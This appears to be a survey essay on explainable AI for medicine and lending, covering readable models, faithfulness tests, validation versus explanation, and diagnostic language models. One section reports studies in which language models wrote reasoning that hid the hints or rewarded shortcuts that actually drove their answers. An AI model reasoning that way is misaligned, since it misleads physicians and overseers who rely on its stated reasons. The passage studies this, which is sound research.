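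The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld that treatment from the people who needed it. The researchers were sure that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk because doctors treat them aggressively too. So they chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma.

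Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. It has the form

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here E[*y*] is the predicted probability of death, *g* converts it to a scale on which effects add up, and β₀ is a constant. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one feature, which a doctor can view as a graph of risk against, say, age. Each *f*ᵢⱼ covers a pair of features and appears as a colored grid. The model had 56 terms, counting both kinds. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843).

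The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph that a doctor could set to zero or redraw. The model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, probably for the same reason. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds heart disease. Caruana believes the old neural network had also learned the chest pain and heart disease patterns, which the rule-based system had missed. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), researchers edited the same model with a physician and also smoothed out a sudden 4.89% rise in the predicted risk of death between ages 86 and 87.

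Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. Asthmatics there had received the same intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk would have scored well. Reading the model can reveal problems that such testing misses. But the researchers and doctors who found the pattern were reviewing a model before anyone used it, with far more time than a physician has for one patient. They also needed medical knowledge to see the danger. Caruana points out that the same pattern would be correct for an insurer forecasting costs.

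A post hoc method might also have found the asthma pattern. Rudin thinks even a post hoc explanation would have revealed that a chest X-ray network relied on the word "portable" printed on the image. The additive model's advantage is that doctors could go through all 56 terms and know that there were no others.

### The FICO credit challenge

A public challenge in lending tested whether readable models lose accuracy. In 2018, FICO released data on about 10,000 applications for home equity credit, with 23 features for each, and asked researchers to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. FICO wanted a black box with an explanation, but a team including Rudin entered a readable model instead, which they describe in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021).

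The model sorts the 23 features into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. Within a group, each feature adds points according to the thresholds it falls below. An applicant with an external risk estimate of 33, for example, gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points for that feature. The model turns each group's points into a probability of default, and a weighted sum of the ten probabilities gives the final risk. Its builders required some features to change the risk in only one direction, so a longer credit history, for instance, can't raise an applicant's risk.

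| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Readable ten-group model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (many combined decision trees) | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Best neural network | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The top four models are effectively tied, since accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test samples. The other models in the table had the same thresholded features and did worse without them, so poor data preparation didn't bias the comparison toward the readable model. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), which describes the original entry, attributes the tie to the data, since each of the 23 features means something by itself and most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data.

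Rudin's team won a special recognition award. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first prize went to IBM for a still simpler model. It had two rules with three conditions each and was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best models. But two rules can only sort applicants into two groups, and a lender often needs to rank them. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the method behind IBM's rules had an AUC of only 0.621.

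FICO chose the winner of its challenge by showing explanations to data scientists who knew lending and asking them to predict the model's output. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%. In the experiment with plates of food, this kind of test, called forward simulation, favored a different explanation from the one that improved decisions. The challenge is good evidence that a readable credit model can be accurate and easy to follow, but nobody tested whether it helped credit officers make better loans.

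### Measuring faithfulness by removing inputs

When a model is too complex to read, researchers need some way to check an explanation against it. The commonest is to remove an input, as the fidelity scores for heat maps do by blanking out pixels. Suppose that a model scores photographs for melanoma with the formula

score = 3*a* + *b* + 0*c*,

where *a* is 1 if there is a ruler in the photograph, *b* is 1 if the mole is dark, and *c* is 1 if its border is irregular. All three are present, so the score is 4.

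| Input | Score after removing it | Score after removing everything else |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, ruler | 1 | 3 |
| *b*, dark color | 3 | 1 |
| *c*, irregular border | 4 | 0 |

An explanation that points to the irregular border is unfaithful, because removing the border does not change the model's prediction. A dermatologist may well find it the most plausible of the three, since an irregular border, unlike a ruler, is a sign of melanoma. The ruler might predict melanoma in the training data only because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them.

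*When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) uses both versions of the test. One removes the inputs an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. The other keeps only those inputs and checks whether the output stays the same. The paper proves that neither result follows from the model's accuracy. In one example, a model diagnoses pneumonia perfectly from X-ray findings. Adding a white blood cell count leaves its accuracy unchanged but splits the credit between two inputs, so the explanation gets worse.

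An average score can also hide failures for some patients. Cornelis and colleagues describe an illustration by Dai and colleagues (2022) in which explanations for men show that a model relies on an irrelevant feature, while explanations for women hide this by highlighting sensible clinical signs. A hospital that checked only the average would not notice that the explanations are misleading for half of its patients.

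The main weakness of removal tests is that something has to replace the removed input. The formula above used zero. Suppose the software instead uses the average over past photographs, 90% of which included a ruler and 10% of which showed a dark mole. Removing the ruler now lowers the score by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and removing the dark color lowers it by 0.9. This reverses their order of importance, although the model and the photograph are the same. With real images, blanking out a patch also creates a picture unlike any the network saw in training, so the score may drop only because the picture is unfamiliar.

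Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, try to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation instead of using removal. Suppose an unfaithful explanation credits 3 points to the border, 1 to the color and none to the ruler. It gives the right total of 4 for the first photograph, but testing it on new cases exposes the mistake. For a new photograph with a dark, irregular mole and no ruler, it gives 4 when the model's score is 1.

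Selbæk and Hammer applied their test to SHAP, LIME and two other methods on 13 real datasets. The best method depended on whether the features were correlated. SHAP did best on the real data, where they were correlated, but a simpler method did slightly better when they were independent. The test adds up one effect per feature, so an explanation can't score higher for describing how features work together.

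They also tested the measures of quality that other researchers use, by damaging explanations on purpose and checking whether the scores fell. Two established kinds failed. One kind's scores didn't fall when the explanation was shuffled, and the other kind, which favors short or concentrated explanations, scored the damaged versions higher than the intact ones.

### Randomizing weights and intervening inside the model

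A different test is whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made saliency maps for a trained image network, then replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed because they mostly trace the edges in the photograph, so they would show a physician a crisp outline of a skin lesion whether or not the network had learned anything about skin.

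The test can rule out a method, but passing it doesn't show that a particular map is faithful. A method that listed the inputs in exactly the reverse order of importance would pass, and so would one that produced noise from the weights, because the output of each would change when the weights changed.

Researchers can also test a claim about a model's internal workings by changing them. If an explanation attributes a diagnosis to the mole's irregular border, they look for the internal activity that seems to represent borders. They then suppress it, or replace it with the activity from a photograph of a mole with a smooth border, and see whether the diagnosis changes. This test gives stronger evidence than finding that the information is present because, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, being able to decode information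 from a model doesn't mean the model uses it.

These interventions have drawbacks too. Forcing a component into a state it would never otherwise reach may produce behavior that never occurs in practice, and when researchers disable one component, another may take over. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation, and found that several different explanations could fit the same network. Orgad and colleagues note that most of these methods also need direct access to the model's weights. A hospital that rents a commercial model doesn't have that access.

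### Why attribution methods disagree

Different attribution methods often produce different explanations for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that data scientists frequently run into such conflicts and settle them with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favorite method.

Explanation methods can disagree even when none of them is wrong. Suppose a fraud model raises its score from 0 to 1 if the device is unfamiliar or the address doesn't match, and a payment has both problems. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 1, so a removal test gives each an importance of zero. SHAP, measured against a payment with neither problem, gives each a half, because it averages over both orders of adding them, and whichever is added first raises the score by 1 while the other adds nothing. The two methods measure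 different things, but the analyst sees only a list of numbers and rarely learns what they measure.

A readable model doesn't remove this ambiguity. The melanoma formula was fully visible, yet either the ruler or the dark color could rank first, depending on the replacement value. But someone who can see the formula doesn't need the ranking. They can check that a ruler adds 3 points and decide that it shouldn't.

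Consumers see a related problem in credit reports. Chen and colleagues describe an agency that, in its notices, praises a customer for using little credit and also warns that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky. Each notice may be true, but without the formula the customer can't tell whether opening another account would raise or lower the score.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

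The reasoning a language model writes out may omit whatever determined its answer, even though it seems to offer a way around these methods. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the first well-known demonstration of this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). On new questions, the models chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

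In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) later tested newer models on medical exam questions. They had a second language model change one fact at a time in a question, such as a patient's symptom, and recorded which changes affected the answer. This is a removal test with a realistic replacement, because each edited question still describes a possible patient. They then compared the facts that affected the answer with those the written explanation presented as important, and found that some explanations misstated which evidence had influenced the answer.

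In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned full marks. The model learned to use the hint almost every time, but on most of the tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

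Medical records contain many similar hints. A referral letter may give another doctor's suspected diagnosis, and a model could adopt it but justify it by the laboratory results. The physician would then treat the model's answer as an independent second opinion, although it was copied from the first doctor.

These figures come from models that their makers have since replaced, so the rates may be different now. They also come from questions that the models could answer without writing out their reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard to complete without it. If that holds in medicine, a physician has more reason to rely on the written steps of a long dosage calculation than on a paragraph justifying a diagnosis the model could have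 given at once. Even then, the steps don't show why the model chose one line of reasoning over another.

### The cost in accuracy

The usual objection to Rudin's proposal is that readable models are less accurate, so patients and borrowers would get worse predictions in exchange for transparency. Her answer is strongest for data in tables. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains why the pneumonia and FICO results may be typical. In medicine and lending, two people with identical records can have different outcomes, and no model can predict that difference. This noise leaves many models with about the same accuracy, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect. When many varied models tie for best, at least one of them is probably simple.

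Rudin also draws on her team's work predicting electrical failures in New York City, where different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. Correcting these improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) goes further and suggests that policymakers could require readable models by default for many high-stakes decisions.

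The theory makes a simple and accurate model likely, but it doesn't guarantee one. *A Machine Learning–Derived Risk Scorecard for Pneumonia Hospitalization in Japanese Old‐Old Adults* compares a short scorecard, which had an AUC of 0.786, with a complex combination of models, which had an AUC of 0.823. Across 1,000 pairs of people, each with one who was later hospitalized and one who wasn't, the scorecard would give the hospitalized person the higher risk about 37 fewer times. But the scorecard's predicted risks matched the observed rates slightly better, which matters to a doctor who acts on the percentage itself.

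How well a readable model performs depends largely on how simple it has to be. Logistic regression did much worse than neural networks on one of the 1990s pneumonia datasets, and IBM's two rules ranked borrowers poorly. Additive models with curves for each feature performed about as well as the black boxes in both fields. Rudin thinks Breiman believed in a trade-off between accuracy and readability because he was considering only linear models and early decision trees. A hospital can test for a trade-off in its own data by training both kinds of model and comparing them, and Rudin has proposed requiring companies that sell black boxes to report that comparison. The readable model will usually take longer to build and need more help from experts in the field, which is a burden for a small organization.

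Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's example of a readable alternative is the prototype network, which might identify a sparrow by how closely its head and throat match those in training images. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But a reader can see only that the network matched two patches, not why it rated them as similar, which may be the important question for a dermatologist.

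Rudin now says that complex neural networks dominate vision and language, which she attributes to the lack of noise in those problems. A photograph of a chair, for example, always contains a chair. Medical images don't fit neatly into this distinction between noisy and noise-free problems. Doctors often can't tell from a photograph whether a mole is malignant, which is why they order biopsies. So neither the chair argument nor the FICO result shows whether dermatology needs a black box.

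For text, the best evidence comes from Steerling-8B, a recent language model built by Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs. It passes its computation through a layer of named concepts before choosing each word. They labeled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. The layer adds up the concepts' contributions, so a user can see exactly how much each one raised or lowered a word's score, and can suppress a concept to see what changes. The model was also trained with parts of its input hidden, which makes removal tests on it more realistic.

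Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the performance lost by adding the concept layer stayed roughly constant as the models grew. This loss is much smaller than many researchers expected, though the comparison comes from the company that makes the model and doesn't include the largest commercial systems. The model is only partly readable, because some of each prediction passes through a channel with no named concepts and an ordinary neural network still determines how active each concept is.

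### Whether faithful accounts are too complex to use

The second objection is that a faithful account of a large model would be useless to the expert it is for. Orgad and colleagues give the example of finding that layers 7 and 9 of a network interact. The finding may be true, but a radiologist needs to know whether the diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features. Even readable models can be too long. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep about seven items in mind at once, and the pneumonia model has 56 terms.

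One reply is that the expert needs to read only the part of the model that applies to the case. A decision tree may have hundreds of branches, but each patient follows only one. In the FICO entry, the display for an applicant with a 95.2% predicted risk lists the four factors that contributed most, and the credit officer can open the full calculation. A colleague with more time can review the whole model before the lender adopts it, as the doctors did with the pneumonia model.

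A short statement can also be faithful without describing the calculation. The same lending system can show an officer that all 700 past applicants who met certain conditions also received a high-risk prediction, which anyone can check against the records. A clinic could report that the melanoma score falls from 4 to 1 when software edits out the ruler. A dermatologist would understand that immediately, and it is true of the model no matter how many layers the network has.

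The objection therefore applies to demands for complete transparency from large models, but not to the requirement that whatever the expert sees be true. An expert can't be sure from a short statement that nothing important has been left out. The pneumonia researchers knew about asthma and could have corrected the neural network for it. They rejected the network because of the patterns they didn't know about, and a hospital with only a list of true statements about a large model is in the same position.

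## The view that tested performance matters more than explanations

Some researchers think hospitals should rely on measuring how often a large model is right, which they can do without understanding how it works, and stop expecting a reason with every output. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) makes this case. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) likewise concludes that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver the trust and transparency their supporters promise for decisions about individual patients. On this view, grading single explanations for helpfulness or transparency has little value, because thorough testing of the model protects patients better.

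### The argument from medicines

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and researchers still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Some treatments with a convincing rationale have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers testing high doses of beta-carotene in people at high risk of lung cancer stopped their trial early because more people developed cancer in the treatment group than in the control group.

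Many physicians also know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. They rely on approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and on scrutiny by other experts. Babic and colleagues suggest treating medical AI the same way, as a "credence good", which people use because they trust someone else's judgment of it.

Supporters of this view also argue that current explanations don't reliably show why a model gave a particular output. Babic and colleagues call what a physician gets from them "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. Harvard Catalyst describes a comparison in which heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays. One suspected cause, according to The Decoder, is that the maps were only 14 by 14 pixels before software stretched them over images about 2,000 pixels wide. A radiologist couldn't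 use a map that misses the disease to confirm a diagnosis, though the map could still be faithful if the model based its output on another part of the image.

Readers then fill in what the explanation leaves out. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia and the heat map marks a part of the left lung that contains a cloudy area, the edge of the heart and several ribs. The physician notices the cloudy area and assumes it led to the diagnosis, but the model may have responded to the edge of the heart. Babic and colleagues warn that people combine explanations with their existing beliefs into a misleading story, which makes them more confident.

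Rudin accepts much of this and concludes that hospitals should use readable models. Babic and colleagues agree when such models perform about as well as less readable ones, which is often the case when the data consist of a few meaningful features. But for images and genetic sequences, they think a rule requiring explanations could exclude the most accurate models and so deprive patients of correct diagnoses.

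Instead, they want regulators to examine how a device performs in the hands of its intended users, with well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. When they wrote, most AI devices had reached the US market through a route that requires makers to show only that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Most of these devices had therefore never met the standard described by the drug analogy. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, still caution that high accuracy on past records doesn't show that a model is useful for diagnosis. They call for tests at other hospitals and on new patients, separate results for subgroups, and monitoring after installation.

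Babic and colleagues would also let people try different inputs and see how a model's output changes. For example, a neonatologist and the parents of an extremely premature baby might use a decision aid together to see how various uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although Babic and colleagues present it as an alternative to explanations. They object mainly to displays that are supposed to reveal the model's reasons.

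### Reliability as a reason to believe an output

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a philosophical basis for relying on tested performance. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. An oncologist can therefore trust a chemotherapy dose from reliable software without being able to follow the calculation.

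Developers can gather evidence of the software's reliability by comparing its answers with known solutions and experimental data, and by checking whether a result depends on a questionable assumption in the model. Hospitals can also examine its record of successes and failures, and experts can assess the software.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't provide this justification by themselves. Suppose a second program explains a skin classifier's diagnosis in terms of the mole's size, shape and color. The physician now needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as hard to inspect. This is a good objection to an unchecked heat map, but it doesn't apply to every explanation. A short scoring table needs no second program, and a clinic can rerun the classifier on an edited image to verify that removing a ruler lowers the melanoma score. Durán and Jongsma themselves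 accept transparency as one more sign of reliability.

They don't think a reliable output is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm correctly reports that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One physician gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the algorithm and want to keep the baby safe. The physicians disagree about how to weigh the risk of sepsis against the side effects, and neither a better validation study nor a description of how the algorithm works would settle that.

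### Where the comparison with medicines fails

A model depends on the data each hospital gives it, whereas a drug has the same ingredients in every hospital. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, differed in reliability between a New York cancer center and a Copenhagen hospital.

A model's warnings can be right less often in one place than in another, even when it detects disease equally well in both. Suppose a model correctly flags 90% of ill patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients at a referral hospital where 300 are ill, it flags 270 ill patients and 70 healthy ones, so 79% of its warnings are right. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where 20 are ill, it flags 18 ill patients and 98 healthy ones, so 16% are right. Testing the model on the clinic's own patients would reveal this difference, but an explanation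 wouldn't.

Drug trials also compare outcomes for patients who receive a drug with outcomes for those who don't, whereas a typical test of a model compares its outputs with past records. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk would have passed such a test. A trial in which doctors used it to decide whom to send home could have exposed the danger, but only by putting asthmatic patients at risk.

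Supporters of testing can reply that the model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested. The reply is sound, but it means that a hospital needs separate test evidence for each use of a model. Explanations also still have a role before a trial begins, because examining a model puts no patients at risk.

### From tested populations to the patient at hand

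A validation result is an average over many patients and may not hold for the one a physician is treating. Suppose a model is right for 950 of 1,000 test patients, but for only 8 of the 20 among them who have had lung surgery. Its accuracy is 95% overall and 40% for the surgery patients. A physician who knows only the overall figure will trust the model far too much when treating someone who has had lung surgery.

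Reporting results by subgroup would help if someone had thought to look at patients who had had lung surgery. Even then, a result from 20 patients is compatible with a true accuracy of about 20% to 60%. Drug trials have the same weakness, and doctors routinely judge whether a result applies to an unusual patient. An explanation might help them do this by showing that the model relied on something surgery changes, but only if the explanation is faithful.

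Monitoring can catch problems that the original tests missed, but it takes time. Suppose a hospital confirms 40 diagnoses a month and a new scanner raises the model's error rate from 5% to 10%. The hospital would see about four errors a month instead of two, which could easily be chance. After six months the count would be about 24 instead of 12, enough to suspect a real change, but by then about 12 more patients would have received a wrong diagnosis. A heat map might reveal the fault sooner, though experiments with biased models give little reason to count on it.

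Some critics also argue that it is unfair to hold physicians responsible for decisions based on outputs they can't explain. Durán and Jongsma reply that physicians already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they don't fully understand. But a scanner gives the physician an image to interpret, while a diagnostic model may give only a conclusion. A physician who disagrees with that conclusion has a general reason to defer to the model, its track record, but has nothing specific to the patient to examine or dispute.

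Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions that distribute scarce resources. If a model estimates kidney damage to decide who receives one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they want a readable model from the start, even if it is somewhat less accurate. The people competing for a machine have a claim to know the rules in advance, and a good validation study can't satisfy that claim.

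### When the model is more accurate than the physician

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, and another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

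*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation. Each case began with a summary of two or three sentences. The physician or the AI system then asked questions and ordered tests, and a separate language model with access to the case file supplied the findings. A diagnosis counted as correct if it would have led to largely the same treatment as the true one.

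The physicians were generalists working alone, though they would often refer such cases to specialists. Every patient in the hard cases was ill, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study of actual emergency cases, in which the lead was smaller. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of those cases and physicians did so in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

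These figures can be used to estimate how much a physician could add by overruling the model. The table assumes that the physician's chance of being right on a case is unrelated to the model's.

| Accuracy (model, physician) | Both right | Only model right | Only physician right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases (83%, 36%) | 30% | 53% | 6% | 11% |
| Simulated emergency cases (80%, 47%) | 38% | 42% | 9% | 11% |
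| Actual emergency cases (67%, 55%) | 37% | 30% | 18% | 15% |

On the very hard cases, a physician who always accepted the model's answer would be right 83% of the time. One who overruled it exactly when it was wrong would reach 89%, but one who overruled it in a random half of their disagreements would fall to about 60%. An explanation therefore has to help the physician pick out the few cases where the model is wrong, and one that merely encourages disagreement would do harm. The potential gain is larger on the actual emergency cases, where the model and physician are closer in accuracy. The true gains are probably smaller in all three rows, because cases that are hard for the model are often hard for the physician too.

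Physicians are most likely to find those cases when they have information the model lacks. Suppose a model estimates from the medical record that a patient with a rash has an 80% chance of a viral infection and a 20% chance of a drug reaction. The patient then mentions taking a relative's leftover antibiotics. If that is ten times as common among patients with drug reactions as among those with viral infections, the odds of 4 to 1 in favor of infection become 10 to 4 in favor of a reaction. The chance of a drug reaction is now 71%, so the physician should overrule the model even if its diagnoses are generally more accurate than the physician's.

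Guo and colleagues write the value of this knowledge as *R*(*H*, *X*) − *R*(*X*), which is how much an ideal reasoner improves by adding the expert's judgment to the data. This value can be positive even if the expert is less accurate than the model on every type of case.

The physician does need to know whether the model has already taken the antibiotics into account. If the 20% estimate included them, adjusting it for them again would count them twice and make the estimate worse. A list of the model's inputs would show whether it had the information. If the antibiotics were in the record but the model might not have used them, the physician could run the model again without them and compare the results. Both checks are useful however accurate the model is, and neither requires explaining how it works internally.

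The Microsoft simulation couldn't measure the value of private information, because the physicians had none. They never met a patient and typed their questions to the same language model that the AI system questioned. A system that asks questions can also obtain some of the information that only a physician would otherwise learn. In one case from the earlier study, MAI-DxO asked a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal about drinking hand sanitizer. The patient admitted it, and a blood test confirmed the poisoning.

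Explanations from a superior model can also point the physician to evidence about the patient. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on the Microsoft study, describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs and bruising. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disorders and missed the cause. MAI-DxO linked the patient's bleeding gums and lost teeth to stomach-bypass surgery and a diet low in fruit, identified scurvy as a possible cause, and ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed it. A physician who wouldn't have thought of scurvy could still check each of these clues and understand the test result. The test would confirm the diagnosis even if the written reasons didn't reflect how the model reached it.

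This works only when a physician can check the answer in time. A low vitamin C level can confirm scurvy within days, but no test can confirm today that a patient will have a heart attack within ten years. For such predictions, the physician has to rely mainly on the model's tested performance and on any relevant information the model lacks. Explanations can also leave out alternatives that the physician should consider. HealthDay (2026) reports a study in which language models were accurate on final diagnoses but worse at listing the other conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms.

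Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will interact with MAI-DxO. According to EconoTimes, researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. That comparison would include whatever the physicians learn from meeting the patients. But if the physicians don't see the system's output before making their evaluations, the comparison won't show whether they would know when to overrule it or whether an explanation would help.

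## The view that explanations should be judged by the actions they make possible

A physician who believes a model's warning still has to decide what to do about it, and a list of the model's reasons may not help. Orgad and colleagues want researchers who study how models work to give serious attention to what people can do with an explanation. Their standard, actionability, applies both to explanations for physicians and credit officers and to findings about a network's inner workings that only a developer would see.

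### Actions, audiences and criteria

Orgad and colleagues call research actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions toward some goal other than understanding models. They grade it on concreteness, which is how precisely the researchers specify the action, and validation, which is how much evidence they have that the action helps. Suppose researchers find that a chest X-ray model sometimes relies on text printed on the image. A remark that this "could inform safety research" would rate low on both scales. Advice to crop out the text and rerun the model whenever a heat map highlights the text would be concrete but untested. It would rate high on validation only after a hospital had followed it and made fewer wrong diagnoses.

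Orgad and colleagues say that successful examples are a small part of the literature. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to the subject, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable. They advise researchers to say who is supposed to act, and list five audiences.

| Audience | Example of an action | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Clean the training data, remove a behavior | Analysis of individual training examples, methods for changing behavior |
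| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Domain experts | Check the model's reasoning, refine how they work | Explanations in terms of features their field uses |
| End users | Trust or override an output | A brief reason in everyday terms, controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules | Summaries of the whole system |

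The criteria depend on the audience. When developers change a model, Orgad and colleagues ask for mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that altering the parts of the model identified in the explanation must have the predicted effect and leave unrelated behavior alone. The finding should also hold in other settings, and the resulting fix should work better than simpler methods. That last condition is hard to meet. On AxBench, a benchmark they cite, rewording the prompt or retraining the model often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

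For experts who use a model's outputs, Orgad and colleagues ask whether explanations improve task performance, whether the expert can understand them, and whether they are reliable, meaning that they change little when the input barely changes. They don't list faithfulness as a criterion for these users. They therefore apply the two rival criteria to different users, transparency to the developer and helpfulness to the physician.

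This removes part of the dispute, because a developer and a physician need different things. But their needs overlap. One of the actions in the table is for domain experts to check the model's reasoning, and a radiologist can't do that with an explanation that misdescribes it. An unfaithful explanation could still pass the tests for experts if a trial included few cases in which the model was wrong. A hospital that adopts these criteria should therefore make sure its trial includes enough of those cases.

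### What an applicant, an expert and a developer can each do

"Actionable" has an older meaning in research on algorithmic recourse, which is advice on what people who received an unfavorable decision could change to get a different one. The word can easily cause confusion because one explanation can lead to three kinds of action.

Suppose a credit model refuses an applicant, and the explanation is that a card balance at 92% of its limit added most to the risk score. The applicant could pay down the balance and apply again. The credit officer could ask for the latest statement, in case the balance was high only because of a large purchase the applicant has since paid off. The developer could check whether the model treats business expenses on personal cards as a sign of financial distress, and correct it if so.

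An explanation can be useful for one of these purposes and useless for another. Nobody can become younger, so research on recourse usually excludes age from its advice. A physician may still need to know that age raised a patient's risk, because age can affect which treatment is safe. The same fact might alert a developer to illegal discrimination.

The three actions also have different criteria for success. Recourse works if the applicant gets the loan and repays it. The officer's extra check works if it improves lending decisions enough to justify the time it takes. The developer's correction works if the model makes fewer mistakes of that kind without making more of other kinds. A paper that shows only that its explanations mention changeable features provides some evidence about recourse and none about the other two.

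### A sepsis alert and what to do next

Sepsis can kill within hours. The standard test, a blood culture, takes at least eight hours, so doctors often have to act before they get the result. Some US hospitals use a module from the medical records company Epic that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five physicians and a nurse who worked with the module, and found that all six had come to ignore it. One said that its alerts came three to four hours after doctors had made the diagnosis. The module did show what percentage each factor contributed to the score, but this explanation was so deep in the interface that only one of the six knew about it. Five also didn't know what to do about a high or low score. One physician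 said it "has not proved helpful to what we do next".

Moving the percentages to the front of the screen wouldn't have solved that last problem. A physician who suspects sepsis can treat the patient, gather more information or wait. Suppose an alert gives a risk of 40% and lists a fast heart rate, a fever and the patient's age. The physician probably knows all three already, and they don't indicate which of those options is best.

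Zhang and colleagues built a prototype called SepsisLab that recommends laboratory tests. It forecasts the patient's risk over the next four hours from whatever data the hospital has. If the forecast is too uncertain, the software fills in the missing test results with many plausible values and measures how much the forecast varies. It then estimates how much knowing the result of each test would reduce this variation, and displays the five tests that would reduce it most.

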